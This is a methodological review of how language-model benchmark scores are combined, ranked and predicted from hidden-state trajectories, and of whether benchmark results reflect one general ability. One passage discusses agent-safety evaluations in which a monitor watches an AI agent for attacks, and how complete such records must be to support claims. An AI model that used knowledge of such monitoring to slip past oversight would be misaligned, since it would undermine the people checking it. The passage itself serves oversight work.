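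Gilda and Gilda attribute the different rankings to real variation in what the models can do. That may explain some of the difference, since the best translators need not be the best models overall. But taking the minimum of the raw scores ranks a BLEU score of 0.26 below 30% accuracy in medicine, and there is no basis for comparing the two. A fairer test would first express each model's score relative to the usual scores in that scenario.

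On other benchmarks, the choice between means hardly matters. *ATLAS* (2026), which tests how models handle long inputs, combines three category scores with the harmonic mean (3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals), which penalises low values more than the geometric mean does. Switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved none of the 26 models by more than three places, and the rank correlations were at least 0.995. These figures don't cover the minimum, which *ATLAS* also tested.

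The scores can still differ a lot. For a model with scores of 90, 90 and 30, *ATLAS* reports an arithmetic mean of 70.0 and a harmonic mean of 50.6, although its formula gives 54.0. The rankings agree so closely probably because few real models have such uneven profiles, or because most models are too far apart for the formula to reverse their order. Neither explanation applies to A, B and C, where the harmonic mean would put B first.

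### Publishing the profile and its minimum together

A report can also publish a minimum alongside the full profile. Solozobov (2026) proposes this in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* for a different kind of profile, which measures whether records are complete enough to reconstruct the decisions of an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. For example, if a safety test reports that a monitor, a second system that watches the agent, detected an attack, nobody can check what this result means without a record of what the monitor saw.

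The profile has eight properties, including what the agent did, whether it had permission, what the monitor saw and which policy was in force. Each property's score is the share of required items that the record contains. Permission, for example, requires four items: the requested action, the decision, the rule behind the decision, and the person or system with authority to allow the action. A record that contains two of these items scores 0.5 for permission.

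Solozobov's definition lists the eight scores first, with the minimum beside them. The minimum covers only the properties that a particular claim depends on. If a record is complete except for what the monitor observed, the minimum is 0 for the claim that the monitor detected an attack and 1 for a claim that doesn't involve the monitor. The mean of all eight properties is 0.875 in both cases, and evaluators may report it only with the full profile.

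This design avoids much of the problem with BLEU because every score is a share of required items. Two scores of 0.5 may still differ in seriousness, since some missing items matter more than others.

The released software doesn't yet calculate this minimum. It checks twelve fields and computes a score closer to a mean. In a demonstration with two artificial records, a release check blocked the one that scored 0.542 and passed the one that scored 0.667. These results don't show how well the minimum would work in practice.

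### Arrow's theorem with properties as voters

An aggregation rule is similar to a voting system if we use only the order in which each property places the models. The properties are the voters, the models are the candidates, and the rule turns the voters' rankings into one overall ranking. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least two voters and three candidates, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

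- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- The result is a ranking of all the models, possibly with ties but without cycles.
- If every property puts one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how each property orders those two.
- No single property always determines the result.

The theorem applies to rules that combine rankings, which leave out the sizes of the differences between models. A rule that uses those sizes can avoid it, as the arithmetic mean does on fixed scales. The mean orders any two models by their own values alone, never produces a cycle, and doesn't let one property decide everything.

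But those sizes must be comparable between properties, in a different way for each formula. For the arithmetic mean, a gain of a given size must be worth the same on every property. For the minimum, it must make sense to say that an invariance of 0.66 is worse than a smoothness of 0.85. The geometric mean needs a true zero for each property but no common unit. For instance, multiplying every model's displacement by ten keeps A, B and C in the same order on the geometric mean but moves B above C on the arithmetic mean.

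*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) applied the theorem to benchmarks, with tasks as the voters. The paper distinguishes benchmarks that average scores from those that use only rankings. HELM used only rankings because it ranked models by win rate, which is how often a model beats a randomly chosen rival on a randomly chosen task.

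In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks. Models 1 and 2 tie with ten wins each, and model 3 has seven. A fourth model then joins and loses to model 2 on every task. It beats model 1 on three tasks, so model 2 gains nine wins and model 1 gains only six. Model 2 now leads by 19 wins to 16, although no task has changed its order of models 1 and 2. (The paper gives 17 wins for model 1, but this doesn't affect the order.)

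Zhang and Hardt also studied 18 existing benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. The more the tasks disagreed about which models were better, the more the overall ranking could shift after a supposedly irrelevant change. For benchmarks that use rankings, that change was adding other models. Zhang and Hardt measured the largest possible shift, so a typical change would alter the ranking less.

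For benchmarks that average scores, the change was adding random labels to a task, which keeps the expected order of the models but narrows the gaps between them. If half of the questions have random labels, a gap of ten points shrinks to about five, and the task has half as much influence on the mean. Anyone who thinks the sizes of gaps are meaningful won't consider this change irrelevant. The result for these benchmarks mainly shows how sensitive they are to weights.

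### When the rankings fit together

Arrow's first condition may be stricter than necessary, because real properties don't produce every possible combination of rankings. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, tested this on HELM's results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They treated each metric as a voter and used pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if more metrics favour it. This rule meets Arrow's conditions except that it can produce cycles. They found one in formal logic:

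| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Among other groups of three models, cycles of this kind occur in 51 of the 57 subjects. Using only rankings also loses the size of each difference. GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on length by a fraction of one character, yet this counts as much as GPT-4's lead of 25 percentage points in accuracy.

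Cycles can't occur if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of metrics is odd. Rankings are single-peaked when we can arrange the models along a line so that, on every metric, rank falls as we move away from the top model in either direction. With three models, this means that at least one of them is never last. In the subject of human ageing, for instance, one version of GPT-4 is best for accuracy and GPT-3.5 is best for time. Another version of GPT-4 is best for length and second on the other two metrics, so the rankings are single-peaked, and it beats each rival by two metrics to one.

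Gordienko and colleagues combined 83 groups of models with 42 groups of metrics. In 1,426 of the 3,486 settings (41%), the rankings were single-peaked in all 57 subjects. This was true of 411 of the 415 settings that used only accuracy metrics (99%), but only 1,015 of the 3,071 that included time or length (33%).

The four accuracy metrics differ mainly in how strictly they match an answer's wording, so their agreement isn't surprising. The settings with mixed metrics are a better guide to a profile whose properties really differ. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the rankings in individual subjects were single-peaked 40% of the time, and the majority order had no cycles 81% of the time. Also, 60 of the 83 groups were random selections of only three to five models, and larger groups were less likely to be single-peaked.

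A majority order can be free of cycles even if the rankings aren't single-peaked. In the earlier three-model example, each model is last on one property, so no arrangement of the models along a line makes the rankings single-peaked. A still beats each of B and C by two properties to one, and B beats C, so the order is A, B, C. A wins despite its invariance of 0.30 because the size of a loss on a property doesn't affect a majority vote.

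When none of their conditions holds, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking the majority order directly for cycles. If it has one, evaluators can look for one model that beats every other. If there is none, they can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Only four of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine learning tasks, met any of the conditions, but 40 gave a consistent order. Another 21 had one model that beat every other, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

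### Choosing a model with or without a composite

Someone who can deploy only one model has to decide which is best. Javaloy and colleagues point out that this always involves some way of comparing the options, even if it is never stated. This is the best argument for a composite score. A person who chooses a model from a table of eight properties has also weighted them, but nobody else can inspect those weights. With a published formula, others can dispute the weights and test whether different ones would change the result.

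Whoever publishes the results can instead leave the decision to readers, for example by reporting the Pareto set, which contains every model that no other model dominates. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Javaloy and colleagues found 487 such models out of 2,148, based on six benchmarks and the cost of running each model. This removes over three quarters of the models without using any weights, but 487 is far too many to inspect by hand. The Pareto set of A, B and C contains all three.

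Measurement error can also keep a model in the Pareto set. A model that is much worse than another on six properties stays in the set if it appears 0.001 better on the seventh. Evaluators could ignore differences smaller than the likely error, but they would have to choose the threshold.

Partial rankings keep more detail than a Pareto set, because they record every pair in which one option dominates the other and leave the remaining pairs unordered. Rodemann and Blocher (2024) used them in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* to compare three algorithms for training neural networks by speed and final performance. They made a partial ranking for each of eight test problems and measured how typical each ranking was of the whole set. The least typical came from a model trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where the simplest algorithm beat two methods designed to improve on it, an exception that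 a single average over the eight problems would have hidden.

Readers can also set the weights themselves. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 135,634 votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. About 30% of the prompts concerned programming. Over 1,000 were just greetings, and voters still chose a winner in 79% of those cases. Each subject's weight in the overall ranking therefore depends on who happened to use the site, and nobody chose it deliberately.

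The researchers built a tool that lets people select the kinds of prompt they care about and see how the ranking changes. Ten people tried it, and their responses suggest that it helped them question the overall ranking. The study was too small to establish whether they chose better models. Rankings based on only a few kinds of prompt use fewer votes, so they're less certain.

When weights are adjustable, someone can easily choose ones that favour a model they already like. Evaluators can make this easier to spot by publishing the weights at which the top-ranked model changes. In the three-model example, these are 0.357 and 0.556 on invariance. Someone who thinks invariance matters more than the other two properties combined, but isn't sure how much more, would then know that the choice is between B and C.

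## Single scores built from reasoning geometry and what they predict

Some researchers build a score directly from hidden states and test whether it predicts something people already care about. Ma and colleagues score whole models and compare the ranking with benchmark results. Others score individual traces and check whether traces with high scores reached the right answer. A single number suits the second task because correctness is a yes-or-no outcome, and the true probability of a correct answer keeps all the information relevant to that outcome. But a score can predict well just by tracking something simpler, such as the length of a trace or the size of a model, so it matters which baselines the researchers compared it with.

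### A health score for whole models

Ma and colleagues compute their "reasoning health score" without marking any answers. It has three components:

- Expressive capacity, $D_{\text{world}}$, is the intrinsic dimension of the vectors that represent the model's vocabulary before it processes any text.
- Trajectory dimension, $D_{\text{stim}}$, is the intrinsic dimension of the top-layer states while the model writes a response, estimated from each state's 20 nearest neighbours.
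- Information volume, $V$, measures how widely those states spread, added up over all directions.

If $d$ is the number of coordinates in a hidden state and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along direction $i$, the volume and the health score are:

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log(1 + d\lambda_i), \qquad H = \log(D_{\text{world}})\cdot\frac{V}{e^{0.1\,D_{\text{stim}}}}$$

Ma and colleagues chose the value 0.1 in advance and used it for every model. A trajectory can have a low dimension and a large volume, like a wire that is one-dimensional at every point but winds through a whole room.

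The researchers arrived at the three components step by step. Trajectory dimension alone didn't reliably predict how well a model reasons. Volume rose from layer to layer while dimension fell, so the two measured different things. The researchers then increased the number of question types from one to thirteen. Trajectory dimension grew more slowly in models with high expressive capacity, which they took as evidence that this capacity keeps reasoning stable.

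The main test used questions from the "Other" group of subjects in MMLU, and each model wrote one response of up to 15,000 tokens per question. The models came from four families: Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion parameters), Qwen3 (0.6 to 32 billion), Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion) and Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output (1.5 to 32 billion). The paper compares the scores with public leaderboard results, charts the correlation for each benchmark separately, and states that the rank correlation with the full score is above 0.9 on all of them. The full score also did better than trajectory dimension alone, or dimension and volume together.

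### Three conditions in one product

Ma and colleagues argue that good reasoning needs all three conditions. Their formula enforces this only at the extremes, where the score is 0 if the volume is 0 or the expressive capacity is 1. Anywhere else, a strength can make up for a weakness, as in a geometric mean. Four invented models illustrate this:

| Model | Expressive capacity | Volume | Trajectory dimension | Health score |
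|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weakness | 1,000 | 500 | 5 | 2,095 |
| Little information | 1,000 | 250 | 5 | 1,047 |
| Diffuse trajectories | 1,000 | 500 | 11.9 | 1,051 |
| Poor vocabulary vectors | 32 | 500 | 5 | 1,051 |

The last three models fail in different ways but get almost the same score, so a low score doesn't show which condition failed. Expressive capacity has very little effect because of the logarithm, and must fall by 97% to halve the score. If the last model's volume doubled to 1,000, that model would score about 2,100 and rank just above the model with no weakness.

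The formula also doesn't account for the warning that too much compression makes reasoning brittle. A lower trajectory dimension raises the score unless the volume shrinks enough to offset it. When the dimension falls from 5 to 4, for example, the score rises unless the volume falls by at least 9.5%.

None of the three components depends on the order of the states, so shuffling a trajectory doesn't change the score. The score therefore can't measure displacement, directness or curvature. This makes one of the paper's control tests puzzling. Ma and colleagues shuffled the "token order within each trajectory", recomputed dimension and volume, and report that their controls didn't reproduce the compact trajectories. But shuffling the recorded states couldn't have changed either value. The test makes sense only if they shuffled the text and ran the model on it again, which their description doesn't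 mention.

Model size is a bigger concern, because the formula for volume includes the number of coordinates $d$, and larger models usually have more coordinates. With the same variances, a model with eight times as many coordinates gains about 1.04 in volume for every direction in which its states vary substantially. Ma and colleagues also found that expressive capacity stays close to the full number of coordinates, so it should grow with model size too. They deny that expressive capacity is a proxy for model size, but they don't test whether the number of parameters alone would rank the models as well as the health score does.

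Trace length could also matter, because a response of $T$ tokens can add at most $T-1$ terms to the volume. Ma and colleagues repeated their measurements on shortened trajectories to check that very long responses hadn't produced the compact shape. But they didn't test length as a rival predictor, or compare the health score with volume alone or with a statistical model that uses the three components separately. They also don't describe testing the score on a separate group of models after choosing its form. The high correlations are good evidence that the score ranks these models much as benchmarks do, but it remains unclear whether it could rank a new set of models of similar size.

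### Distance scores for individual traces

Scores for individual traces avoid the problem of model size if researchers compare only traces from the same model. Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, did this with three reasoning models, each with about 14 billion parameters, on graduate-level science, competition mathematics and route planning. They divided each trace into blocks of 500 tokens and averaged the hidden states within each block. They then computed three separate scores at every layer and averaged each over the layers:

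- Net change is the displacement from the first block to the last, divided by the number of blocks.
- Cumulative change is the total distance travelled from block to block.
- Aligned change is the average cosine of the angle between each step and the overall displacement. If all the steps have the same length, this equals directness.

Correct traces tended to have more net change (mean AUROC 0.71), less cumulative change (0.74) and more aligned change (0.73). The best alternative, a measure of how the state's direction changes from layer to layer, reached 0.67, and scores based on the probabilities of the final answer reached at most 0.59. The three change scores need no training. When Vilas and colleagues used them to choose between several traces for the same problem, accuracy rose by 2.6% on average compared with a majority vote, with up to 70% fewer tokens.

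All three scores could partly be measuring trace length. As a random walk gets longer, its cumulative change grows, while its net change and aligned change fall, like the directness that Gjølbye and colleagues studied. So if shorter traces are more often correct, each score would predict correctness in the direction that Vilas and colleagues found, even if correct and incorrect reasoning moved in the same way. Their main comparison doesn't include trace length as a competing predictor.

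How a trajectory is reduced to one number can matter as much as which trajectory is measured. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) tracks a model's uncertainty about its answer after each step of reasoning. The odds of a correct answer were 2.5 times as high when uncertainty never rose, but the total fall in uncertainty, computed from the same sequence, had almost no relation to correctness (a correlation of −0.06). Keeping only the 73.7% of traces in which uncertainty never rose increased accuracy by 5.8 percentage points, while selecting traces by length increased it by 2.6 points.

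### Step size across tokens and layers

*Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, by Kotaro Furuya and Takahito Tanimura of Hitachi, proposes a score that treats layers unequally. They began with one small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, and one ordinary model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the reasoning model, hidden states changed more from token to token in correct traces than in incorrect ones, across many layers. Changes from one layer to the next were also larger in correct traces, but only at a few depths. The ordinary model showed little of either pattern.

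Their score, called StALT, averages the change from token to token, with more weight on the layers that change the state most. At token $t$, the weighted change is:

$$A_t = \frac{\sum_l e^{c_{t,l}}\,s_{t,l}}{\sum_l e^{c_{t,l}}}$$

Here $s_{t,l}$ is the distance between the layer-$l$ states of token $t$ and the token before it, and $c_{t,l}$ is the distance between token $t$'s states at layer $l$ and the layer below. StALT is the average of $A_t$ over the trace. Because the weights grow exponentially with $c_{t,l}$, three layers that change the state by 1, 1 and 4 get about 4.5%, 4.5% and 91% of the weight. Real differences are large enough for one layer to take nearly all the weight, so StALT is in effect the average distance between consecutive tokens' states at the most active layer, the one that changes the state most. When Furuya and Tanimura used only that layer at each token, AUROC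 on two datasets changed by less than 0.001 for all five reasoning models.

They tested it on three larger Qwen3 models, two reasoning models from other families and two ordinary models. In this table, the first number in each cell is StALT's AUROC, and the second is the AUROC from simply counting tokens and preferring shorter traces:

| Questions | Three Qwen3 models, mean | SmolLM3-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
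|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.69 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.63 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.77 |
| Science and engineering (MMLU-Pro) | 0.79 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.72 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
| Other subjects, such as law and history (MMLU-Pro) | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.56 / 0.72 |

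StALT predicts correctness about as well as the token count in the Qwen3 models, and slightly better on science. In both reasoning models from other families, the token count is the better predictor on every dataset. Those two models are the fairest test, because Furuya and Tanimura first saw the pattern in a Qwen3 model. They also found that StALT still predicts correctness among traces of similar length, which is good evidence that it doesn't just reflect length, but they checked this in only one Qwen3 model on one dataset.

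The weaker signal on knowledge questions is also hard to interpret. For the Qwen3 models, StALT's mean AUROC falls from 0.79 in science and engineering to 0.69 in the other subjects, excluding a miscellaneous group. Furuya and Tanimura take this as a sign that StALT tracks extended reasoning and not recall. But the AUROC for token count also falls, from 0.75 to 0.68, so errors in these subjects may be harder to predict in general. Hidden states can carry a strong signal about factual answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.913 on one set of factual questions for a classifier trained on the hidden states of Qwen3-14B. The comparison is uneven because that classifier learned from marked answers and StALT uses none, but it suggests that StALT misses information about recall that the hidden states contain.

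Furuya and Tanimura compared StALT with each of its two components, the unweighted changes between tokens and between layers, but not with a predictor that uses both. They also replaced distance with cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between successive states. For the Qwen3 models on GSM8K, this gave AUROCs of 0.16 to 0.19. They conclude that the signal lies mainly in the size of the movement, not its direction.

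That conclusion doesn't follow, because an AUROC of 0.17 is as informative as one of 0.83 once we reverse the score. Reversing it is natural here, since similarity is the opposite of change. The reversed angle score does as well as StALT on GSM8K (0.81 to 0.84 for both) but worse on MATH-500 (0.64 to 0.67, against 0.69 to 0.78 for StALT). Direction may therefore be a second useful property that StALT leaves out.

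Their experiments on Qwen3-4B also give a reason not to use StALT to compare models. On mathematics problems with whole-number answers, turning on the model's thinking mode raised both accuracy and StALT. On GPQA, it raised accuracy but lowered StALT. Fine-tuning the model on worked solutions to the mathematics problems slightly raised its accuracy on them but steadily lowered StALT. A higher score can therefore indicate a correct trace within one set-up, even when a more accurate set-up has a lower average score.

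An average can also hide changes within groups. When Furuya and Tanimura put complete worked solutions in the prompt, the overall average StALT stayed close to its original level, although the average fell among both correct and incorrect traces. Suppose the average falls from 10 to 9 for correct traces and from 6 to 5 for incorrect ones. If the share of correct traces rises from 50% to 75%, the overall average is 8 both before and after.

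GeoR is a score that combines the movement of hidden states across layers with an adjustment for question difficulty. The adjustment is sensible because a high score may otherwise only mean that the question was easy. Bi, Yan and colleagues (2026) present GeoR in an ICML paper with the same main title as Zhou and colleagues' study. They tested it on eight reasoning models and seven benchmarks, and in their abstract they claim better results than existing methods but give no figures. Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, compute a score without hidden states. They turn overlapping passages of the trace into vectors and measure how these converge towards reference points for the answers, so their score could work with models available only through a text interface.

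### Predicting correctness before the answer

In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict, before the model gave its final answer, whether its solution would be correct. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to solve GSM8K problems in numbered steps, and recorded the hidden state just before each step and just before the marker for the final answer. The distance between the hidden states for the first two steps was almost the same in correct and incorrect solutions (170.1 and 169.8). The distance from the last step to the answer marker was smaller in incorrect solutions (101.6) than in correct ones (115.0).

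The classifier uses the state just before the answer marker and the change over the last step, reduced to 128 numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Its best AUROC was 0.87, so a randomly chosen correct solution scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 87% of the time.

The 0.87 figure comes from one training run and the model's best layer. Over three runs, the best layer averaged 0.852. Sun and colleagues call this "mid-reasoning" prediction, but the classifier uses a state recorded after the model finishes its last step, when the text may already contain the result. Features from the first two or three steps gave an average of only 0.61 to 0.63 across layers.

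This study has the best check on length. The number of steps alone gave 0.649, and the classifier still reached 0.847 after Sun and colleagues balanced the data for length. All the solutions came from one model, so model size can't affect the comparison. Sun and colleagues tested the classifier on new problems but not on a new model, so the result doesn't show whether it would work for larger models or other families.

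It is less clear whether the path matters at all. In repeated runs by Sun and colleagues, a classifier that used only the final state scored 0.859, and one that also used the last movement scored 0.853, a difference well within the variation between runs. The final state therefore seems to contain nearly all the information the classifier could use, although Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness also depends on how the model reaches that state.

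### Causes and other tasks

A good AUROC doesn't guarantee that most flagged solutions are wrong. Sun and colleagues' classifier flagged 12.3% of the 1,319 test problems, or about 162, and the model got 90 of those wrong. When they made the model add another step to the flagged solutions, it corrected 26 of the 90 errors but made 14 correct answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose by 0.91 percentage points. The score identified many errors, but it didn't indicate what had gone wrong or which change would help.

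Another of their methods did better on longer problems by using more than the score. They calculated the average position of correct solutions at each step and, whenever a new solution strayed too far, moved its hidden state back towards that average. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 83.0% on problems with six steps but hardly changed on problems with five or fewer. This is stronger evidence about causes than a prediction, because Sun and colleagues changed the hidden states and observed the effect. The correction depends on the direction in which the solution has strayed, which a probability of being wrong doesn't include.

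The classifier also transferred poorly. Trained on GSM8K, it reached 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. Its lowest result, 0.60, came on GSM8K itself when the prompt no longer asked for numbered steps, and was worse than counting steps had achieved in the original format. Classifiers that recognise which step the model has reached still worked well in all three tests, with accuracies of at least 0.83. Sun and colleagues conclude that tasks share the overall layout of the trajectory, but that the signs of a correct answer are specific to each task. Such a score would need to be refitted for each new task using answers marked right or wrong, as Jiang and colleagues do with TRACED.

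## Why benchmark results often look one-dimensional

Benchmarks tend to rank language models in similar orders. A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in science and coding too, and this is the best evidence that one number can summarise a model. The agreement might come from a single general ability, or from newer and larger models being better at almost everything. The difference matters to anyone choosing between two models released in the same month, because they can't use the release date to tell which is better.

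### Components and factors

The analysis starts from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Benchmarks use different units, so researchers rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the first component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

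If there are $k$ benchmarks and every pair has the same positive correlation $r$, the first component's share of the total variance is

$$\frac{1+(k-1)r}{k}$$

If every pair of ten benchmarks has the same correlation, the first principal component accounts for 28% of the variance in standardised scores when that correlation is 0.2, 55% when it is 0.5 and 91% when it is 0.9. A large first component therefore shows that the benchmarks correlate strongly, but it doesn't explain why.

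Factor analysis adds an assumption about where the correlations come from. With one factor, it describes the rescaled score of model $i$ on benchmark $j$ as

$$z_{ij} = a_j g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's value on the general factor, $a_j$ is the benchmark's loading (how strongly it depends on the factor), and $u_{ij}$ is everything specific to that benchmark, including measurement error. If the specific parts are unrelated, two benchmarks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 correlate at 0.72.

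A component's share is a percentage of the total variance, but researchers often report a factor's share as a percentage of only the variance that benchmarks have in common, so the two figures aren't comparable. If researchers extract only one factor, its share of the common variance is 100% by definition.

Many researchers use parallel analysis to decide how many dimensions are real. They generate random tables of the same size and keep a component only if it is larger than the corresponding component in 95% of them. This check is necessary for small tables because chance alone can produce a large first component. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, shows that with seven models and five unrelated benchmarks, the first component explains more than about 58% of the variance in one out of 20 random tables.

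The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor in 1904 to explain why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Krakauer separates this statistical pattern from the stronger claim that one underlying capacity causes it. Tests that draw on some of the same skills can produce the same pattern. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each benchmark score is the sum of 60 of them, chosen at random. Two benchmarks share 36 skills on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.6. The first principal component of ten such benchmarks accounts for about 64% of the variance, although no skill is more general than any other.

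### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes a single score for each model called the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which gives each model one ability, $C_m$, and each benchmark a difficulty, $D_b$, and a slope, $\alpha_b$. The expected score, from 0 to 1, is

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

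A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small gain in ability raises the score a lot, but the benchmark separates models only within a narrow range of ability.

The method can compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Suppose that two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and that model 1 scores 88% on the easy one while model 2 scores 27% on the hard one. Model 3 scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. Its ability is therefore about 3 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and equal to the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is about 3 units more difficult. Model 1 is 2 units above the easy benchmark. Model 2 is 1 unit below the hard benchmark, which is also 2 units above the easy one, so the two models have the same ability.

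Epoch AI fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together, so a model's score can change when other models' results are added. The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It only scores models that have at least four benchmark results.

The formula assumes only one dimension. Two models with the same ECI have the same expected score on every benchmark, and a model with a higher ECI should do better on all of them. Real models depart from this, and Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which are in effect a small profile. A model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 does as well in mathematics as a typical model with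 a general index of 160.

### How large the first dimension is

Several groups have analysed tables of this kind. Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models, 19 of which had results on all five main benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses a public leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis and counts each reasoning setting of a model as a separate configuration. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a factor analysis of 156 models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI, and another Epoch AI page compares benchmarks in pairs.

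| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component has 90% of the total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | First component has 79.4% of the total variance |
| Epoch AI, components | Those with at least 8 scores | Those created since 2023 | First component has about half of the total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | One general factor |
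| Epoch AI, pairs | At least 5 in common per pair | 17 | Median rank correlation of 0.73 |

All of these results point to a strong first dimension. According to Krakauer, the first dimension usually explains 40% to 60% of the variance in human test batteries, and most of the percentages for models are higher.

The percentages also depend on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. If all 17 benchmarks in Epoch AI's comparison correlated at 0.73, the first component would explain about 75% of the variance, but in Epoch AI's own component analysis it explains only about half. That analysis leaves out benchmarks from before 2023. Epoch AI also filled each of the many gaps in its table of scores with an estimate based on the five most similar entries, which could raise or lower the correlations.

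Subject matter affects the correlation between benchmarks less than we might expect. Epoch AI reports a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. (Its notes on method reverse these two figures and count 15 benchmarks instead of 17.) If the main text is right, a coding benchmark predicts how models rank in mathematics nearly as well as it predicts how they rank on another coding benchmark.

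### The effect of a shared time trend

The main objection to these figures is that models released years apart would rank similarly on almost any test. Suppose that a model's score on each of ten benchmarks is the sum of two parts:

- a time trend, which is the same on all ten benchmarks and has a variance of 4 across models
- a strength specific to that benchmark, which has a variance of 1 and is unrelated to the model's other strengths

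Each benchmark then has a variance of 5. Any two have a covariance of 4, because they share only the trend, so they correlate at 4/5, or 0.8. The first principal component accounts for (1 + 9 × 0.8)/10, or 82%, of the variance. Anyone who saw only this figure might conclude that the models have a powerful general ability.

If we keep only models released on the same date, they all have the same value for the trend and differ only in ten unrelated strengths. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 0, and each component accounts for 10% of the variance, though in a real sample the first would account for a little more by chance. A model's results on nine benchmarks don't help predict its result on the tenth, so the single number that separated old models from new ones can't help anyone choose between these models.

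Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations. One of its datasets, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Another benchmark, Fiction.liveBench, covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking of models has more room to differ from those of other benchmarks.

We can test the objection by predicting each score from the model's release date, subtracting the prediction and repeating the analysis on what is left. When Krakauer did this, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks stayed positive, averaging 0.71, so the time trend explains only part of the first component.

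Zhu found a similar drop in newer data, captured in July 2026. The first of three factors accounted for 74.5% of the common variance before the adjustment and 59.6% after it, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point drop. Counting each base model only once increased the drop to 24.1 points.

Adjusting scores for release date removes real progress, because newer models have better data and training. It also fails to remove other differences that affect every benchmark, such as model size. Companies often release a large model and a small one on the same day, and the large one is usually better at nearly everything.

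Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the dominant factor in results from the Open LLM Leaderboard is mostly a stand-in for a model's number of parameters. Zhu reports that subtracting the scores predicted from model size lowered the average correlation between tests in Kearns's data from 0.64 to 0.48.

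Kearns's solution, the structured capabilities model, uses a model's size to help predict its capabilities, then uses those capabilities to predict its test results, allowing for measurement error. Kearns reports that this removes the dominant factor, fits the data better for its complexity than ordinary factor analysis, and predicts results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than methods based on scaling laws, which predict performance from size. If that is right, much of the general factor in this leaderboard adds little information beyond the parameter count. But many companies don't publish parameter counts for their leading models, so a general score would still be useful as a substitute.

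### What remains after the first dimension

In Epoch AI's analysis, the second component is only borderline statistically significant. It gives positive weights to benchmarks in which a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or playing a factory-building game, and negative weights to some tests of vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all versions of Anthropic's Claude and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, which is why the title uses the word "Claudiness".

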